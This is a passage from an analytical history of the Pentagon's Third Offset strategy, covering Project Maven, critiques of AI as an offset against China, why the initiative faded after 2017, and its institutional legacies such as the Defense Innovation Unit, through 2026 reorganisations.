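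Lieutenant General John Shanahan, who ran the project, said that analysts stared at screens for 6 to 11 hours at a time, AIwire (2017) reported. Analysts usually typed anything of interest into a spreadsheet, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017). Shanahan estimated that such routine tasks took up 80% of their time.

Maven's software used computer vision to pick out and label objects in the footage. Analysts still had to judge what the objects meant, which Shanahan described as what "only humans can do". In Work's terms, the project combined a learning system with human-machine collaboration. Its output could help the military choose targets, but Maven was not itself a weapon. By fiscal 2020 the Pentagon was asking for $221 million for the project, with about $45 million a year to follow, according to the Department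 of Defense budget document *Algorithmic Warfare Cross Functional Team (AWCFT)*.

Google supplied some of the early technology. In 2018 many of its employees protested against working on what they called the business of war, and the company decided not to renew its contract. Gentile and colleagues regard this as a blow to the Third Offset, which relied on commercial companies to lead in AI.

Project Maven survived because other companies were willing to do the work. One of them, the data-analysis company Palantir, built the Maven Smart System. In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five of the military's combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*).

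By September 2026, more than 100,000 personnel were using the Maven Smart System, according to a Pentagon official (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). It also supported logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). In August the Pentagon directed $244 million to Palantir through 2027, though Palantir also does other work for the military (Jamison, 2026, *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027*).

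Few projects that begin with one narrow task spread as far as Maven has. But these figures measure only its use, and they come from officials with a stake in its success. Work's theory predicts that commanders will decide faster or better with such a system than without it, and the figures do not show whether they do.

### Would AI offset anything?

James Hasik, a professor at the National Defense University, doubted that AI suited the problem. China's advantages were that it had more missiles and would be fighting close to home. Drone swarms might make up for some of this, but quick decisions would not give a ship more interceptors once it had fired those it carried. Hasik thought lasers and railguns, if they could be made to work, were more likely to offset a missile barrage.

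AI might even help China more than the United States. American expeditions depend on ports, airbases, carriers and large stocks of supplies, which are good targets for intelligent weapons. Hasik compared the risk to Britain's launch of HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, which made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own, giving Germany a chance to catch up.

He also doubted that the United States could keep a lead in AI, because much of the best work was commercial and China could get the same technology. China was also investing heavily. Venture capital there rose from $12 billion in 2011–2013 to $77 billion in 2014–2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *What Next for the Third Offset Strategy?*, though this went to many kinds of business.

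Work conceded in 2015 that AI would be available to everybody and that "we shouldn't count on a lasting advantage". He compared this to the years between the world wars, when every major army could get tanks, radios and aircraft, but Germany gained its advantage by combining them in a new way of fighting. In his view, the United States could accept fast followers as long as it stayed a "fast leader", with new concepts and units to match each new technology.

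Hasik replied that little of this organisational work had been done, and that Work himself kept returning to technology. Work's own statements support Hasik's view. Although Work complained in September 2016 that it drove him crazy when people said the Third Offset was AI and autonomy, in May he had called it "really kind of simple at its core" and described it as a hypothesis that AI and autonomy would lead to a new era of human-machine collaboration and combat teaming (Defense One, *DOD's Third Offset Strategy*, 2016).

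Events since then support Hasik's view on the spread of the technology. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a freely downloadable AI model that came close to the best American ones. That September China's military paraded uncrewed combat aircraft and large underwater drones through Beijing. A parade shows little about how well troops can use their equipment, but China clearly has access to the technologies that Work wanted to combine.

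Any advantage the United States has is therefore more likely to lie in how its forces use AI, as Work argued. Maven is some evidence for this, since getting 100,000 people onto one system is an organisational achievement as well as a technical one. But it is far from a new way of fighting on the scale of AirLand Battle. It also does not remove Hasik's doubt about numbers and distance. Better targeting can make each missile more effective, but the fighters in Martinage's example would still need their tankers.

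## Why did the initiative fade after 2017, and what did it leave behind?

The Third Offset outlasted the Obama administration by about eighteen months. President Trump took office in January 2017 more willing than Obama to treat China as a rival, and Work stayed on as deputy secretary for another six months. But James Mattis had replaced Ashton Carter, who had strongly supported the initiative, as defense secretary. Mattis told General Selva that the Third Offset was a way to obtain new capabilities, around which the Pentagon could then build strategies, and not a strategy itself. Asked at a conference that October whether the Third Offset still existed, Selva said it did and repeated what Mattis had told him.

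Selva later told Gentile and colleagues that Mattis had dropped the label and had boiled most of the idea down to delivering information promptly to whoever needed it. The Congressional Research Service noted in December 2017 that Mattis did not use the term, although he spoke about innovation in hearings and at the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office.

Work left in July 2017. His successor, Patrick Shanahan, was a former Boeing executive who preferred orderly routine to disruption. The Breakfast Club prepared papers to brief him, including a history of the senior panel. Kathryn Harris, who had worked on the initiative, recalled that Shanahan chaired the panel only once. According to Greg Grant, the panel last met in June or July 2018. When it became clear that Shanahan did not want the panel to continue, Grant's successor told the Breakfast Club that the club was closing too.

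### Did it end because it had succeeded?

In January 2018 Mattis published a new National Defense Strategy, the Pentagon's main statement of its priorities. He wrote that "inter-state strategic competition, not terrorism, is now the primary concern" and called China a strategic competitor. He also listed AI and autonomy among the most important technologies and acknowledged that private companies drove much of the innovation. Work had argued for all of this since 2014, when the White House would not accept such language about China.

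Gentile and colleagues conclude that the Third Offset ended largely because Work had succeeded. Harris thought the panel had done its job and was no longer needed. Elbridge Colby, who led the drafting of the National Defense Strategy (NDS), told them that the Pentagon "could not have had the NDS without the Third Offset". Colby is more credible than Work on this point because he was sharing credit for his own document, though he too had some involvement in the Third Offset.

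The loss of a sponsor fits the order of events better. Work had left and Mattis had downgraded the initiative months before the strategy appeared. The job was also unfinished. In *The Role of Offset Strategies in Restoring Conventional Deterrence* (Manea 2018), an interview published the same month as the strategy, Work said that the new operational concepts and organisations were still at a very early stage. The strategy could take over the panel's job of persuading officials that China was a rival, but it could not develop those concepts or make the services and intelligence agencies coordinate their projects.

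The most likely explanation combines the two. The panel stopped because Work was no longer there to run it, and few people fought to save it because its least popular idea had become official policy. Harris's account is consistent with this. She compared Work to the founder of a start-up and Shanahan to the manager who comes in afterwards, and thought the initiative would have achieved less if they had served in the opposite order.

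It is also uncertain how much the Third Offset shaped the strategy. Gentile and colleagues credit it with a significant role, but they accept that nobody can show a direct link and that the change might have happened anyway. Trump had campaigned on confronting China, and Carter, Winnefeld and O'Sullivan were thinking along similar lines by 2014. Selva worried that the next secretary might discard the ideas, because they had entered one document without becoming established in the institution. The central idea lasted at least until the 2022 strategy, which still treated China as the Pentagon's main challenge.

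### The Defense Innovation Unit

On 3 August 2018, within weeks of the panel's last meeting, Shanahan made another part of the initiative permanent: Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), which became the Defense Innovation Unit. He had little use for Work's committee but was willing to keep an organisation with a defined job.

Carter had proposed DIUx in a lecture at Stanford in April 2015. Silicon Valley companies sold to a world market and had little reason to make something that only the Pentagon would buy. Carter's model was In-Q-Tel, the venture capital firm the CIA had set up in 1999 to find useful technology. In-Q-Tel takes a share of the companies it invests in, which put some founders off, so DIUx offered them contracts instead. After DIUx had a difficult first year, Carter replaced its director with Raj Shah, from a cybersecurity company, and had Shah report directly to him.

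Shah started a project only if some part of the military wanted the result and would help pay for it. DIUx might contribute $1 million and the service $2 million. DIUx then described the problem to companies and asked for solutions. It took an average of 60 days to go from this request to a contract, and expected delivery within six months. DIUx used "other transactions", agreements exempt from many of the usual procurement rules. Congress created the authority for them in 1994 to help the Pentagon obtain commercial research, according to the Congressional Research Service, and later extended it from DARPA to the rest of the department.

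One early project came from the Navy SEALs, who wanted better body armour for the first person to enter a building. When that proved impractical, DIUx steered them to five engineers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who built a small drone that could enter a room, map it with lasers and find the people inside. A second drone would blow open the door. The contract cost $1.5 million, and Shah said the technology was ready within a few months.

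This was useful, but it would not offset the Chinese military, and Gentile and colleagues say the same of all the unit's projects. Shah replied that their real value was to show the Pentagon a different way to buy things, and that the Pentagon would have rejected a multibillion-dollar proposal outright. An early article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, had similarly suggested that the Third Offset's true innovation might be organisational. This is a fair defence of a new office, but it could also excuse an office that never delivered anything large.

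Congress was slow to trust the unit. Coletta's *Navigating the Third Offset Strategy* (2017) reports that Republicans worried about investments of well under $100 million. One draft of the 2017 defence bill would have withheld a fifth of the unit's authorised funding until Carter reported on its results. Yet in the defence act for fiscal 2024, Congress wrote the unit into law and gave its director direct access to the secretary. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 10 U.S.C. § 191 and Section 8044* (2026), a Justice Department opinion on the unit's legal status, recounts this history.

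The Pentagon needed that opinion because Defense Secretary Hegseth had reorganised its technology offices in January 2026. He made the Defense Innovation Unit a "field activity", a category for organisations that serve the whole department, and put it under the supervision of Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Breaking Defense reported that Michael had taken control of the unit in August 2025. The Justice Department's lawyers found that the new status gave the unit's director more control over money and staff without changing its mission or size. The unit also announced that its core mission was unchanged (Defense Innovation Unit, 2026).

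Owen West, the new director, cut DIU's seven technology portfolios to three: drones, autonomous warfare and "kill webs", which link sensors to weapons. These are closer to Work's battle networks than the unit's early, more general search for commercial technology was. In October, West left to run a new office for drone procurement and Travis Metz became acting director, according to *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’* (Vincent, 2026).

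### The Strategic Capabilities Office

The Strategic Capabilities Office is a less clear part of Work's legacy, because Carter had set it up in 2012. Its director, Will Roper, described three ways to get more from equipment the Pentagon already owned: giving a weapon a new mission, combining systems to do something none could do alone, and adding commercial technology.

The SM-6, an air-defence missile that the office adapted to hit ships, was an example of the first. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the US Navy expected to strike targets on land more often than to fight other fleets. It filled its ships' launch tubes with land-attack and air-defence missiles, leaving less room for anti-ship weapons. Newer Chinese and Russian anti-ship missiles outranged its remaining one, the Harpoon. The adapted SM-6 gave the Navy a better weapon at a reportedly modest cost.

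The office's budget rose from $125 million in 2014 to $530 million in 2016. Gentile and colleagues believe the Third Offset helped, which is plausible, but Carter, who had founded the office, became defense secretary in February 2015 and would have had his own reasons to support it. He made the office permanent in November 2016.

In 2019 the Pentagon's research chief, Mike Griffin, tried to move the office under DARPA. Senior officials objected that extra layers of oversight would slow it down, and Congress placed it directly under the deputy secretary instead. It stayed there until 2026, when Hegseth made it a field activity under Michael's supervision, alongside the Defense Innovation Unit.

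Hegseth ordered this change in the Department of War memo *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026), where he wrote that both organisations succeed because they are "small, fast, and focused". Mike Brown, a former director of the Defense Innovation Unit, disagreed about the focus. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*, he said the Pentagon had created these offices and its AI office with good intentions but had never made their purposes clear enough. He compared the confusing result to letting "1,000 flowers bloom".

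### The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

Shanahan ordered the creation of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018 to spread the use of AI across the military. Harris told Gentile and colleagues that one could "draw a direct line" from Work's panel to the center. At the one panel meeting Shanahan chaired, officials briefed him on Project Maven and why AI should be a priority. Harris believed the conversations that followed led to the center.

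The timing fits, but this is one participant's belief about another person's reasons, and Gentile and colleagues cite nothing from Shanahan to confirm it. The connection with Maven is firmer, because the center's first director, Lieutenant General John Shanahan (no relation to Patrick Shanahan), had come from running Maven. Work had started Maven and put it under the panel, so the center owed something to his initiative even if the briefing changed nobody's mind.

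The center lasted less than four years as a separate organisation. In 2022 the Pentagon merged it with other data and software offices to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. In January 2026 that office became one of the six organisations in Michael's new structure, as DefenseScoop reported.

By November the Pentagon had renamed it the Super Intelligence Office on President Trump's order. According to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, experts were urging the Pentagon to tell the public more about the office, as it had under the previous name.

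### How well did it work?

In 2021, Gentile and colleagues judged the Third Offset by three tests. They thought it was too early to say whether it had offset, or would offset, Chinese and Russian capabilities. They considered it a success on the other two, because the 2018 strategy had adopted its main principles and the initiative had helped the Pentagon cooperate with Silicon Valley.

Gentile and colleagues acknowledge that, during its short life, the Third Offset did not produce a set of capabilities that cancelled those of China and Russia, which is the test its name implies. On that narrow view, they write, it might have achieved little more than the Pentagon's earlier enthusiasms for new technology. They reach a favourable verdict by setting that test aside and treating the initiative mainly as an effort to change how officials thought. Work did want to change their thinking, but his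 purpose was to enable American forces to deter or win a war.

Gentile and colleagues are also generous in their verdict on Silicon Valley. The Defense Innovation Unit gave companies a quicker way to work with the Pentagon, but Google's withdrawal from Maven showed that slowness was not the only obstacle. They do not count how many of the unit's products the military came to use widely, which would measure cooperation better than the unit's growth does.

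The study acknowledges most of its limits. It drew on few internal documents, relied on interviews with participants and was not intended as an audit. It could not discuss the classified long-range research programme, which was probably where any new weapons would have come from. Christine Wormuth, who had sat on the panel, was by then the RAND programme director who gave the study its resources and guidance. Her role is another reason to want evidence from people outside the initiative, though it does not make the findings wrong.

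In 2017 the Congressional Research Service reported that some outside analysts thought the Pentagon was pursuing technology for its own sake and applying the same solution to every defence problem. Others expected the initiative to fail because of the procurement system. A few considered it an excuse for more spending, although Carter's research and development request for fiscal 2017 was $72 billion, an increase of less than 1% after inflation.

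The Congressional Research Service raised several questions for Congress, including how to divide authority between the Pentagon's leaders and the armed services, and how to get prototypes into use faster. Congress had already voted to split the Pentagon's acquisition office in two, hoping that a separate research chief would give technology more weight. Hegseth's reorganisation in 2026 was another attempt to solve much the same problem.

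Coletta, a political scientist at the US Air Force Academy, thought the initiative struggled because it was run from the top. In the earlier offsets, he argued, a few powerful officials could direct large projects against a well-understood enemy. The Third Offset depended on finding useful ideas in small companies that senior officials had never heard of. This required mid-level officers who understood both the military and start-ups and were free to take risks. Coletta compared these officers to riverboat captains and thought the Pentagon had almost none.

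Coletta's argument is more an analogy than a test, and he treats Carter, not Work, as the initiative's main author. But it helps explain why the panel and the label disappeared so soon after a few people left. The Defense Innovation Unit is a partial exception. It recruited reservists to do something like the job he described, though he doubted that short tours would be enough.

Work told Gentile and colleagues in 2019 that he saw the 2018 strategy as essentially the Third Offset. He also saw the Third Offset's influence in multidomain operations, a newer concept for combining attacks from land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. In the Manea interview, however, he repeated his 2015 warning against expecting a lasting advantage, and applied it to the new concepts as well as the technology. He added that NATO had no Third Offset concept comparable to its 1980s plan for striking the later waves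 of a Soviet attack.

One concept he did describe, Raid Breaker, shows how much remained to be done. A defender facing guided missiles has to stop nearly all of them, because a single one that gets through may destroy its target. Raid Breaker would use automated sensors and very fast projectiles fired from guns to stop more missiles at a lower price, so attackers would need ever larger and more expensive salvos. It directly addressed Hasik's point that faster decisions do not give a ship more interceptors. It would succeed only if each defensive shot cost much less than the missile it was meant to stop, but Work acknowledged that interceptors still cost much more than the weapons they faced.

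Officials behind the latest drone and AI programmes have shown little interest in linking their work to the Third Offset. The Defense Innovation Unit did not mention it when announcing its new status, and it is also absent from Vincent's account of the billion-dollar Drone Dominance Program and the planned Autonomous Warfare Command. The name appears in the Office of Legal Counsel opinion only because the lawyers cite the Congressional Research Service's 2017 paper to explain what the Strategic Capabilities Office does. These omissions are weak evidence that the Third Offset did not influence the programmes, since the Trump administration has little to gain from crediting an Obama-era initiative.

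The new command for uncrewed and autonomous warfare is a better measure of how far Work got, because he had insisted that technology would bring an advantage only if the military built new organisations and concepts around it. Hegseth announced the command in September 2026, nine years after Work left office. That December, officials were still working to near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.
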